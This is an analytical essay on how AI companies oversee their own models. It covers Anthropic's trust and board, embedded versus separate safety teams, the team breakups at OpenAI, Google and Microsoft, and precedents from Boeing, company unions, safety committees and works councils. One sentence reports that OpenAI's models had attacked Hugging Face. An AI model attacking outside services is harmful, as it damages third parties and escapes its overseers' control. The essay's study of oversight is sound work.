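Suppose that Anthropic's executives plan to release a model in two weeks and the trustees think it is dangerous. The trustees can't order a delay. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing explicitly denies them authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They would have to work through the directors:

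1. The trustees ask for the test results and for any reports by outside evaluators, then advise the executives and the board to wait.
2. If the executives refuse, the trustees try to persuade the directors. When all seven vote, any four can tell the executives to hold the model back.
3. If too few agree, the trustees replace up to three of their own directors. The new directors still lose by four votes to three if the designated director and the founders' three choices favour the release.
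4. The trustees then try to remove the designated director. The nominating committee can send this to the employees, and if they keep the director, the release goes ahead.

The third and fourth steps could easily take longer than two weeks, since the trustees would have to find new directors willing to join during a fight. The directors would also know how much money a long delay could cost. By Zinner's figures, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments come due in the year after September 2026, or roughly $190 million a day. The company raised enough in November to survive a month's delay, but its share price might fall sharply.

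The Trust probably has more influence over Anthropic's long-term conduct than over its response to a sudden emergency. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary decisions. It wanted them to make sure that its leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks, even if that delayed their release. Trustees who see the company taking too many risks can choose more cautious directors over the following year. Directors who expect this may ask harder questions before the trustees act.

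The trustees could also look for directors who would vote to give the safety and risk committee a clear right to hold back a model. If the board adopted such a rule, the committee could act within days, without waiting for the Trust to replace anyone. The rule would need a majority of the board, so the Trust's three secure directors would have to persuade at least one more.

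## Ethics and safety teams that report to the people they check

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee learn about most dangers from the companies' own staff. Those staff usually report to managers who have to build and release the product, and who control the staff's budgets, assignments and promotions. A company can use that control to weaken an internal team without telling it to keep quiet.

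Suppose a company hires five people to make its AI products fairer. Everyone involved may sincerely want this, but the team can't change a product itself, so it needs a product manager to show it the product early and lend it engineers for tests. The manager has to launch by the end of the quarter, and a proper test takes three weeks. The team learns to ask only for what the manager can spare. To get more, it argues that an unfair product would lose customers or attract lawsuits, and it drops the worries it can't put a price on. At the annual review, the members who helped with launches do best. If the team is still a nuisance, the company can merge it into a product group or stop filling its vacancies.

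### What ethics staff told researchers

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people who handled ethics at well-known technology companies, all with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Two were outspoken workers with no supervisory role, and the rest led teams or held similar posts. The researchers also attended meetings of these "ethics owners" and studied what the industry wrote about itself.

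They found that ethics staff had to work within three beliefs common in the industry: that its talented engineers can be trusted to judge what is right, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best products. So staff who wanted to challenge a product tended to offer a checklist or a piece of software, which could leave colleagues thinking that they had dealt with ethics. Ethics staff also had to talk about money. One interviewee said that ethics never earns a company anything, but it "can save you a lot of money".

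An ethics team can persuade a firm by arguing that a harm will cost it money, but this fails when the people harmed can't sue, complain loudly or take their business elsewhere, and they may be the people who most need an ethics team.

Metcalf and colleagues also noticed that companies learn mainly from each other's public scandals and rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch. This makes ethics teams hard to judge, because outsiders hear about their failures more often than their successes.

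In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the daily work of ethics staff. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, for 30 to 70 minutes each. They included four people who worked in machine learning without an ethics role, to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff.

Most product teams were friendly to the ethics staff but short of time. Product managers controlled budgets and engineers' time. They often asked for an ethics review only after their teams had trained the model, when any change could delay the launch. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and told them she was there to help make a better product.

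Company targets can make it hard for ethics teams to restrict harmful features. One intern's company earned money from users' attention, and his team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone find evidence that strong, and without it the company left the feature alone by default. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations are especially bad for ethics staff because they have little formal authority and depend on their relationships with colleagues.

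Some managers saw no need for the ethics staff. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Both samples are small and non-random. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom refused, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. Those who refused may have had worse experiences to report, or may have been content. Neither study counted how many harmful products the ethics staff had stopped or improved.

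Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff did change some products, and they don't dismiss the jobs as ethics washing. But success depended heavily on who happened to be on the product team. A few interviewees worked at companies with a compulsory assessment early in development, after which a sensitive product could go to a committee for approval. These interviewees mostly liked the process. Many others wanted ethics reviews to become as routine as privacy and security checks, and expected a law to make their managers take the work more seriously.

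### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

Boeing shows how far a law can protect people who check their own employer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, lets some Boeing employees approve designs, inspect parts and witness tests on its behalf, but Boeing pays them. The unit that does this work had more than 1,000 members by 2024.

Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, at the height of its work to certify the 737 MAX airliner. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. More than 520 people took part, and 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% believed it had happened more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and their double role. According to DeFazio and Larsen, who chaired the committee and its aviation subcommittee, 29% worried about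 the consequences of reporting pressure.

Other figures from the survey were better for Boeing. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. According to Business Insider, more than 80% were confident that they could address their concerns. If the same people answered the questions about confidence and consequences, at least 9% were confident about raising a concern but worried about what would happen to them afterwards.

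A Boeing employee acting for the FAA asked about the danger of repeated activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed the question and decided that repeated activation was no worse than a single one. In October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times before a Lion Air flight crashed. It activated four times before an Ethiopian Airlines crash the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. The employee was not afraid to raise a valid concern, but colleagues could settle the matter inside the company.

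After the crashes, Boeing moved the unit away from its design engineers and business units and appointed an ombudsperson to help its members. Congress ordered a review by an expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. The panel published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

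The panel concluded that the new structure had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but hadn't ended them. Retaliation was still possible through a member's salary or place in the ranking for furloughs (unpaid leave). Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Some engineers had a new supervisor on paper but still reported to the old one. The person who set an engineer's pay could also help judge, in a yearly audit, how well that engineer had done the FAA's work.

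FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either group.

The panel couldn't measure how much the reforms had helped because Boeing gave it no figures when asked. It calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

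Separating checkers from the people they check reduced interference at Boeing, which is a reason to do it elsewhere. Boeing's experience also suggests that moving a team on the organisation chart does little if its members' old managers still influence their pay and careers. Safety staff at AI companies start with less protection than Boeing's checkers, because they don't act for a regulator.

### Teams at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

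Google's Ethical AI group, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, studied the harms of technology that Google was building. In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw it or take Google employees' names off it, and said it ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying and offered to arrange a leaving date if Google refused them. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, but she said Google had fired her.

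In February 2021 Google put the group under a new executive, Marian Croak, and dismissed Mitchell, whom it accused of moving company files to outside accounts. In May, Croak said Google would double its AI ethics staff to 200. The extra staff could do more research, but they also knew what had happened to the group's leaders. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed in 2022 still cited Gebru's departure as evidence that the work was risky.

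Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven. In a recording obtained by journalists, a vice-president explained that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft dismissed the remaining members in March 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said its overall spending on responsible AI had grown. Staff who worked closely with product teams were thus easier to cut than a separate office, though they may have been more useful to designers.

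OpenAI broke up three teams with safety or its mission in their remit in less than two years:

| Team | Task | Ended | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Learning to control AI systems much more capable than people | May 2024 | Both leaders left, and the remaining work moved to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing OpenAI and society for artificial general intelligence | October 2024 | Its leader resigned, and OpenAI spread the staff among other teams |
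| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Early 2026 | Seven staff moved to other teams |

When OpenAI announced Superalignment in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team reportedly never got it, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's total computing power grew. A tenfold increase would have reduced it to 2%.

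Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had also shrunk, from about 30 people to about 16 by August. He didn't think those who left had coordinated their departures, and described people "individually giving up".

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, complained that the company had placed tighter and tighter limits on what he could say in published research. He still encouraged people to work there. OpenAI offered to fund his independent work, but he hesitated to accept because the money might make him less independent, or appear to.

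### The 2026 reorganisation at OpenAI

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The team promoted OpenAI's mission rather than testing models for danger, so disbanding it probably mattered less for safety than its name suggests.

In July, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the head of research, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research who also led alignment. She became vice-president of research and safety, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to her. In a memo seen by WIRED, Chen said the demands on safety were growing because OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner.

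TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Chen's argument that safety staff would now influence models and launches earlier and more directly. Critics replied that a safety team inside research would find it harder to delay a product. Both could be right. Glaese's background in alignment is a point in OpenAI's favour, since Chen could have chosen someone who knew only how to build products. But she now has to settle disputes between two groups that report to her, and she will probably be judged on the research's progress as well as its safety.

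More safety staff left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year, and that Achiam had left too. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the company's Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July. People change jobs for many reasons, but a head of ethics who leaves within a year has had little time to learn whom to ask and whom to trust.

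In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. The news alarmed people because it came weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report, then added OpenAI's reply: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. TNW admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

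In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for inaccurate information and said it understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. But the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published OpenAI's denial. The report and the denial both describe separate leaders for separate risks, and the team's former head has moved to another job. They differ on whether this still counts as a team.

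The arrangement wasn't entirely new. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to other work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down by April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he led the team for about five months. So the reported break-up may have changed less than it appeared from the headlines, but OpenAI has rarely kept one person in charge of catastrophic risks for even a year.

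Someone should still combine the separate findings, because a model might be dangerous only when its abilities work together. For example, a model with fairly good hacking skills is much more worrying if it can also copy and improve itself. Jain could combine the findings, but she also runs the rest of the safety work. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by naming the person who writes the overall assessment and saying whether that person can raise a disagreement with someone above Glaese and Chen.

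### Review councils at other companies

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice-president for responsibility, Helen King, have chaired a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews projects against Google's AI principles. Shane Legg, a co-founder, has led another council, which focuses on the risks of very advanced AI. In 2025 the company's safety framework began requiring an internal governance body to accept a safety case before the general release of models with certain dangerous abilities.

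When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never named the members. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had turned down DeepMind's long-standing request for more autonomy, and that a board of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

Anthropic gave much of the job of checking safety to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy it adopted in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The officer, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, so Anthropic combined research and safety at the top, much as OpenAI later did under Glaese.

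Microsoft has had an internal committee on AI ethics, called Aether, since 2017. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist who helped lead it, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of the committee's advice. This is better evidence of influence than most companies offer, though Horvitz didn't name the customers and was describing his own committee.

A council of executives can stop a project that a junior ethics researcher could only complain about. Its members know the product, and colleagues can't easily ignore them. But they share responsibility for the company's growth and usually own company stock. They may be very good at stopping a small product that would embarrass the company, but much worse at stopping the one it depends on. Microsoft could give up some facial recognition customers at fairly little cost, but holding back its main AI model for six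 months would cost Google far more.

### Integration or separation

The main argument for having safety researchers work alongside the engineers who build the models is that they learn about problems early enough to act on them. An embedded researcher hears about a strange test result the same afternoon, and can suggest a different training method before the company has spent millions of dollars on the old one. The interviews by Ali and colleagues support this, since ethics staff had more success when they joined a project early. With a central team, people may also file warnings and then forget them.

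The argument for separating safety teams from the people they check is that employees are reluctant to block a project when their boss needs it to succeed. An embedded researcher may spot a danger early but describe it a little too gently. Colleagues who have worked together for months may also come to share assumptions. Boeing's reforms are the best evidence for separation, although Boeing changed several things at once and didn't measure the results.

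The two sides are partly talking about different steps, since a safety team has to notice a problem before someone can act on it. In an invented example, an embedded team notices 80% of serious problems and gets the company to act on half of those, while a separate team notices half and gets action on 80% of those. Either way, the company deals with 40% of its serious problems. If the embedded team could get action on 80% of the problems it notices, the company would deal with 64%.

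A company could aim for the higher figure by letting safety staff sit with the engineers while a manager outside research sets their pay, reviews their work and hears their appeals. This would give them both good information and an independent boss. They would still face some social pressure from working every day with the people they check, and their manager would need to understand the technical work well enough to reward it fairly.

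David Robinson doubts that better rules would be enough. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches before he left in the autumn of 2026. He thinks the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI. The company replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a separate safety department would face the same rush, though it might be freer to object.

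OpenAI could use its own records to show whether its merger helped. For the year before July 2026 and the year after, it could publish how early safety staff saw each model, how many tests they planned and finished, and how many of their warnings led to a change. It could also publish whether people who recommended delays were promoted as often as their colleagues. A count of accidents would be less useful, because newer models can do more damage and OpenAI tightened its monitoring in the same period.

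A fairer comparison would cover several projects at once, with the company choosing at random which ones get embedded safety staff who report to research and which get embedded staff with a separate boss. Outside assessors could then plant known faults in test versions of the models and record who found each one, how long the warning took to reach someone with the power to stop the project, and whether that person stopped it. The assessors would have to keep the timing secret, since staff who knew when the test was running would look harder.

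## Company unions, joint safety committees and works councils

Safety staff would be harder to overrule if their colleagues elected them to a committee that managers couldn't appoint, reward or dissolve. Mines and factories have had elected committees for more than a century, but employers have often controlled them.

### Rockefeller's plan and the ban of 1935

In April 1914, during a coal strike in Colorado, National Guard troops and mine guards attacked a camp of strikers' families at Ludlow. *The Employee Representation Plan*, from the Steelworks Center of the West, counts seventeen dead, including women and children. Many Americans blamed John D. Rockefeller Jr., the chief stockholder of the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, whose miners were on strike. In 1915 the company introduced an employee representation plan at his request. William Mackenzie King, later prime minister of Canada,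 advised him on it.

Every year the miners elected representatives from among themselves to meet with an equal number of managers. Joint committees discussed safety, health, housing, education and disputes. According to the Steelworks Center of the West, managers seem to have made a serious attempt to deal with complaints, and the plan settled scores of them.

But the company still refused to recognise the miners' own union. The representatives worked for the company and had no outside organisation to support them if managers said no. Many of the company's miners and steelworkers joined national strikes in 1919, so the plan evidently hadn't satisfied them.

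According to Rees's *Representation and Rebellion* (2010), the plan stayed in use until 1942 and became a model for other employers around the world. *Employee Representation Movement*, an early account, reports that government labour boards made many plants set up works committees during the First World War.

Critics called these bodies company unions. They multiplied after a 1933 federal law gave workers the right to organise, because an employer facing a union could say that its workers already had representatives. By 1934 they covered more than a million people. The National Labor Relations Board's 1992 ruling on such committees, *Electromation, Inc*, quotes a manager at the Greyhound bus company who wanted members who "work for the interest of the company and will not be radical". A Bethlehem Steel worker paid by the company for his committee work told senators that the money "certainly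 does not bias us".

Senator Robert Wagner thought workers needed representatives who were "not subservient to the employer with whom they deal". A company union gave workers the appearance of representation and made them less likely to organise a real union. The head of the American Federation of Labor told senators that no company union had ever signed a wage agreement. In Gamson's terms, employers had co-opted their workers by accepting the workers' spokesmen while conceding very little.

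Congress passed Wagner's National Labor Relations Act in 1935. Its section 8(a)(2) forbids an employer to dominate a labour organisation, interfere in how it is formed or run, or support it with money.

### Electromation's action committees

Electromation made electrical parts in Elkhart, Indiana, with about 200 workers and no union. In late 1988 it was losing money, so it cut its attendance bonus and replaced the next year's pay rise with a lump sum. Sixty-eight workers signed a petition against the new attendance policy. The company's president, John Howard, met eight employees and proposed "action committees" on subjects such as absenteeism, pay and bonuses. He later testified that their reaction was "not positive". He told them the company couldn't afford to return to the old terms, and they accepted the committees as better than nothing.

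Managers wrote each committee's goals and decided it would have six employees and one or two managers. Employees volunteered on sign-up sheets, and the company paid them for their time. On the bonus committee, the company's controller rejected the workers' first proposal as too expensive. He thought their second was affordable, but it never reached Howard. The company withdrew from the committees after the Teamsters union asked for recognition in February 1989.

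The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, first had to decide whether the committees were a labour organisation. The legal definition covers any group in which employees take part and which exists at least partly to deal with the employer about pay, hours, grievances or working conditions. "Dealing" means the group makes proposals and managers consider them, or appear to. A suggestion box doesn't count. A representation committee must also speak for other employees in some way, and Electromation's managers had expected members to collect their colleagues' ideas.

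The Board then found that the company dominated the committees. Managers had thought of them, designed them and limited what they could discuss, and the committees had no real existence without managers' support. Since managers also sat on them, the company was in effect on both sides of the bargaining table. Electromation hadn't known about the union's campaign when it set up the committees, but this made no difference because a company can break the law without intending to keep a union out.

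In December 1992 the National Labor Relations Board ordered Electromation to disband the committees and post notices saying so. The Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the order in 1994 in *Electromation, Incorporated*. Multinational Monitor (1993) reports that the Teamsters had won a new election before either ruling, after an earlier decision by a judge, and had a contract a few months later.

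### Whether the ban blocks useful cooperation

Employers complained that the law also forbids committees that workers like. Baird (1993), an economist writing for the Cato Institute, said that companies were already abandoning their joint committees just when foreign competition made workers' ideas more valuable. The Board's 1993 ruling against safety committees at the chemical company DuPont seemed to support him, although DuPont's workers had a union and the company had bypassed it. In 1996 Congress passed a bill to relax the ban, but President Clinton vetoed it.

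The objection has some force, because a worker with no union may reasonably prefer a compliant committee to no committee at all. In 1939 the Supreme Court upheld an order to disband a committee at a Virginia shipyard even though the workers seemed happy with it.

The Board answered that workers' satisfaction is a poor test, because members of a successful company union see it as their own free choice. It left open whether a programme purely about quality or efficiency would be lawful, and one of its members, Dennis Devaney, wrote separately that the Act gives employers "significant latitude" to involve their staff. The ban is blunt, but it still lets a company negotiate with a committee that its workers created and control, so Electromation could have discussed bonuses with its workers' own representatives at any time.

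The law is also slow. *T-Mobile USA, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 2024, dealt with T-Voice, a group the phone company T-Mobile had created for its 17 call centres in 2015. T-Mobile picked the representatives, who collected colleagues' "pain points" and took them to managers. When a representative asked for 45 extra monitors, managers bought them and credited T-Voice in the company newsletter. T-Voice also got credit for free Wi-Fi and a charging station in the break room. An outside union had been trying to organise the same workers since 2009.

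T-Mobile never denied that it dominated T-Voice. It argued that T-Voice wasn't a labour organisation, because its members made proposals individually and mostly about matters other than working conditions. The Board agreed at first but later reversed its decision, and in January 2024, almost eight years after the case began, the court upheld an order to disband the group. An employer that expects to lose may still find the delay worthwhile, especially if the only penalty is to close the committee and post a notice.

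Section 8(a)(2) would probably not stop an AI company from choosing every member of a staff panel on dangerous models, writing its agenda and abolishing it at will. The section covers groups that deal with pay and working conditions, not product safety. The ban might apply if the panel began to negotiate over workloads or bonuses, so the company would have a reason to keep it away from those subjects, even though both can affect safety.

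### Do joint safety committees prevent injuries?

Joint health and safety committees can be judged by how many people get hurt, which is rarely possible for ethics boards. *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995) compares 432 private manufacturing sites from a 1990 survey of British workplaces. It groups the sites by whether they had a committee and whether unions chose its worker members, and adjusts for factors such as size, industry and region.

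Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, later tried to repeat the analysis with the same survey. These are the two teams' estimates for committees that dealt only with health and safety:

| Arrangement | Injuries per 1,000 workers, Reilly and colleagues | Injuries per 1,000 workers, Nichols and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Managers decide alone | 10.6 | 5.1 |
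| Committee, unions choose all worker members | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Committee, unions choose some | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Committee, unions choose none | 5.7 | 4.1 |

British safety officials cited the original estimates as evidence that sites with union safety representatives and joint committees had over 50% fewer injuries. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's main union federation, also relies on the study in *The Union Effect*. But even the original estimates don't show that union appointment is what reduces injuries, because sites whose committees had no union-chosen members had almost as few injuries as sites where unions chose every member.

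The repeat analysis found much smaller differences, and none of those in the table was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues attribute this to the original model, which had 42 variables for only 432 sites. Some categories contained just a handful of factories, so small changes in the sample could change the results a lot. In a simpler comparison, sites with any kind of joint arrangement had 2.9 injuries per 1,000 workers, against 3.4 at sites where managers decided alone. The difference just missed the usual standard of significance.

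Data from a 1998 survey also gave mixed results. One version of the analysis found almost no benefit from joint arrangements, while another put the injury rate at 26 per 1,000 with them and 36 without. Other researchers using the same survey found higher injury rates at sites with some kinds of committee. Nichols and colleagues conclude only that managers shouldn't handle safety alone.

The effect of unions on safety is hard to measure, partly because dangerous workplaces give people a reason to unionize. *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain* (Litwin, 2000) found that unions tend to form in accident-prone workplaces and then reduce injuries there, so a simple comparison could make a useful union look harmful. Unionized workers may also report more of their injuries. Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) addressed this by looking separately at deaths and serious injuries,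 which are hard to hide. Unionized American mines had fewer of both but reported more minor injuries.

In 1979, Ontario made joint safety committees compulsory in most workplaces with 20 or more workers. Lewchuk, Robb and Walters (1996) compared injury claims at Ontario workplaces before and after the change. Injuries that led to time off work fell where managers and workers already had some sympathy for running safety together. The benefit was much harder to find where the law forced a committee on people who didn't want one. This may be partly because managers who welcome committees probably take other precautions too.

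In 1991, Oregon began requiring most employers with more than ten workers to have safety committees. David Weil (1999) compared inspections at workplaces with and without unions to see how this affected the enforcement of safety law. Workers at unionised workplaces already used their legal rights more, and the gap widened after the committees were introduced. Weil measured enforcement rather than injuries, so the study doesn't show how many accidents the committees prevented. It does suggest that committee members use the same legal powers more effectively when they can call a union for advice.

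### Ontario's right to stop dangerous work

Ontario later gave some committee members stop power. Workers or their union choose at least half of a committee's members, and at least one member from each side must complete official training to become "certified". A certified member who thinks the work is dangerous can act as follows:

1. The member asks a supervisor to investigate, and the supervisor must do so promptly.
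2. If the member still thinks there is a danger, a certified member from the other side investigates too.
3. If both agree, they can order the employer to stop the work.
4. If they disagree, either can call a government inspector, who decides.

The danger must involve a breach of safety law and be so urgent that any delay could seriously endanger a worker. The law forbids employers from punishing members for using these powers. Members who stop work recklessly or in bad faith can lose their certification.

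The employer's member can refuse to agree, so workers usually can't stop the work by themselves. But the refusal brings in an outside inspector, which gives managers a good reason to fix the problem before the visit. Ontario's labour board can also let a certified member stop work alone at an employer where the joint procedure hasn't protected workers well enough.

An AI company could copy most of this procedure. Two trained people, one chosen by safety staff and one by managers, could pause a training run together, or call in an outside assessor if they disagreed. A pause would be easy to reverse if they were wrong. Defining what counts as a danger would be harder. A missing guard on a saw is visible to both sides and breaks a written rule, while people can look at the same AI test results and honestly disagree about the risk. Ontario's law also protects workers, whereas a dangerous AI model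 would mostly harm people outside the company, so new rules would be needed to cover them.

### Representatives whom the company paid

An outside union doesn't protect workers if the company can bribe its leaders. Fiat Chrysler funded a training centre in Detroit that it governed jointly with the United Auto Workers (UAW). Between 2009 and 2016 the company's executives illegally paid UAW officials more than $3.5 million, much of it through the centre. Some of the money paid off the mortgage of General Holiefield, the union vice-president in charge of bargaining with the company. Officials also bought luxuries with the centre's credit cards.

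Prosecutors said the Fiat Chrysler executives wanted concessions in bargaining. The company's American arm pleaded guilty in 2021 and agreed to pay a $30 million fine, and several executives and union officials went to prison. Nobody knows how much better a contract honest union officials would have negotiated.

The workers had several safeguards. Their representatives belonged to a large national union with its own money, and federal law had banned most payments from employers to union officials since 1947. But the law allowed companies to fund joint training, so bribes could be passed through the training centre and look legitimate. The company and the union had equal numbers of people in charge of the centre, but this didn't prevent the bribery because both sides were profiting. Convention delegates, rather than ordinary members, elected the UAW's top officers, and the same group of leaders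 had dominated the conventions for decades. After the scandal, a court-appointed monitor began supervising the union, and members voted to elect the top officers themselves.

Volkswagen's case involved a works council, an elected body that represents all the employees at a German workplace. Works councils have considerable legal rights. For example, an employer needs the council's consent to change overtime or install technology that monitors staff. Members keep their normal pay while they serve, and the law forbids the employer to reward or punish them for council work. Dismissing a member is very difficult.

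Klaus Volkert led Volkswagen's works council from 1990 to 2005 and sat on the company's supervisory board, where workers' representatives hold half the seats. The company secretly paid him nearly €2 million in special bonuses over about a decade. It also paid for trips and prostitutes for council members and gave money to Volkert's girlfriend. Peter Hartz, the personnel director who approved the bonuses, received a two-year suspended sentence in 2007. Volkert received a prison sentence of two years and nine months in 2008.

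Volkert's job was safe, so the company had little to threaten him with, but it could still bribe him. Workers could vote him out, but they couldn't see what he earned. The law already banned the payments, but a personnel director who controlled the money could hide them for years. An auditor chosen by workers to check representatives' pay regularly would probably have caught the bonuses much earlier.

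Even honest people can find the German pay rule hard to apply. A mechanic who has led a works council for 20 years might otherwise have become a senior manager, and the company has to guess what that person would have earned. In 2023 Germany's highest criminal court overturned the acquittal of Volkswagen managers who had approved very high pay for later council members.

AI companies legally give their staff a large financial interest in the company, which can influence an elected safety representative without a bribe. A representative with $5 million of unsold shares could lose $500,000 if a delayed release cut the share price by 10%. The company could let representatives sell their shares or move them into a broad fund when they take office, as long as everyone got the same terms whatever they said about safety.

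### Workers on company boards

Staff could also elect some of the directors, as Germany has required at many companies for decades. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) tested the effect using a 1994 reform that ended the requirement for new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees. Older companies of the same type and size still had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, so the researchers compared companies founded shortly before the reform with those founded shortly after it.

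Worker directors had no clear effect on wages. They didn't reduce investment, though many economists had predicted they would, and the companies that had them owned more buildings and machinery. In a 2022 review of studies from several European countries, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer found that the effects on workers and companies ranged from zero to small and positive.

They suggest three explanations. Worker directors may have too little power, because shareholders' representatives can usually outvote them. Even on a German board with equal numbers of worker and shareholder representatives, the chair normally comes from the shareholders' side and can break a tie. Workers in these countries may also already have plenty of informal influence, so a board seat adds little. Finally, unions may have settled wages and other important matters elsewhere.

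Worker directors may also come to share the other directors' views, though the research doesn't establish how often this happens. The results on investment have a simpler explanation, since people who want to keep their jobs have good reason to support a new factory.

None of this research measured whether worker directors stop dangerous products, but it is a reason not to expect much from a minority of board seats alone. Anthropic's employees may get a vote on one director in some circumstances, but that director would still need other directors to agree before changing anything.

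### What staff at AI companies have

The evidence is strongest for having an outside organisation support representatives, although much of it is correlational and the British results are weak. A union can pay for a lawyer or a technical expert, and its officials don't all depend on the same employer. Protecting representatives' jobs should make them readier to object, but the committee studies didn't test that separately. The case for giving them a right to stop work rests mainly on the reasoning that managers listen harder to someone who can do so. The three measures probably reinforce each other. For example, a right to stop work is of little use to someone who can lose their job for using it.

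| | Outside organisation | Protection for representatives | Right to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's certified members | A union, at unionised workplaces | Law against reprisals | Yes, usually jointly with the employer's member |
| Volkswagen's works council | The union IG Metall | Strong protection against dismissal | Can block some changes to working conditions, but not a product |
| Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | No recognised union | No elected representatives to protect | No |
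| Google DeepMind's London staff | Unions that want recognition | Legal protection for union activity | No |

AI researchers have a different kind of bargaining power because they are hard to replace. OpenAI's staff used it in November 2023, when they threatened to resign together to get their chief executive back. But such a threat works only when most of the staff agree, so it doesn't help a small safety team whose colleagues want to launch.

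The most serious attempt to organise is at Google DeepMind in London. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and that April the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's staff wanted to join the Communication Workers Union. On 5 May 2026 that union and another, Unite, formally asked for recognition. *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (Alliance News, 2026) reports that the staff wanted to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI.

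*Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals* (Particle.news) reports that the staff wanted Google to restore its old ban, create independent ethics oversight and let people refuse projects on moral grounds. A right to refuse a project is weaker than a right to stop it, because a manager can give the work to someone else. Refusals could still delay a project if only a few people knew how to do the work.

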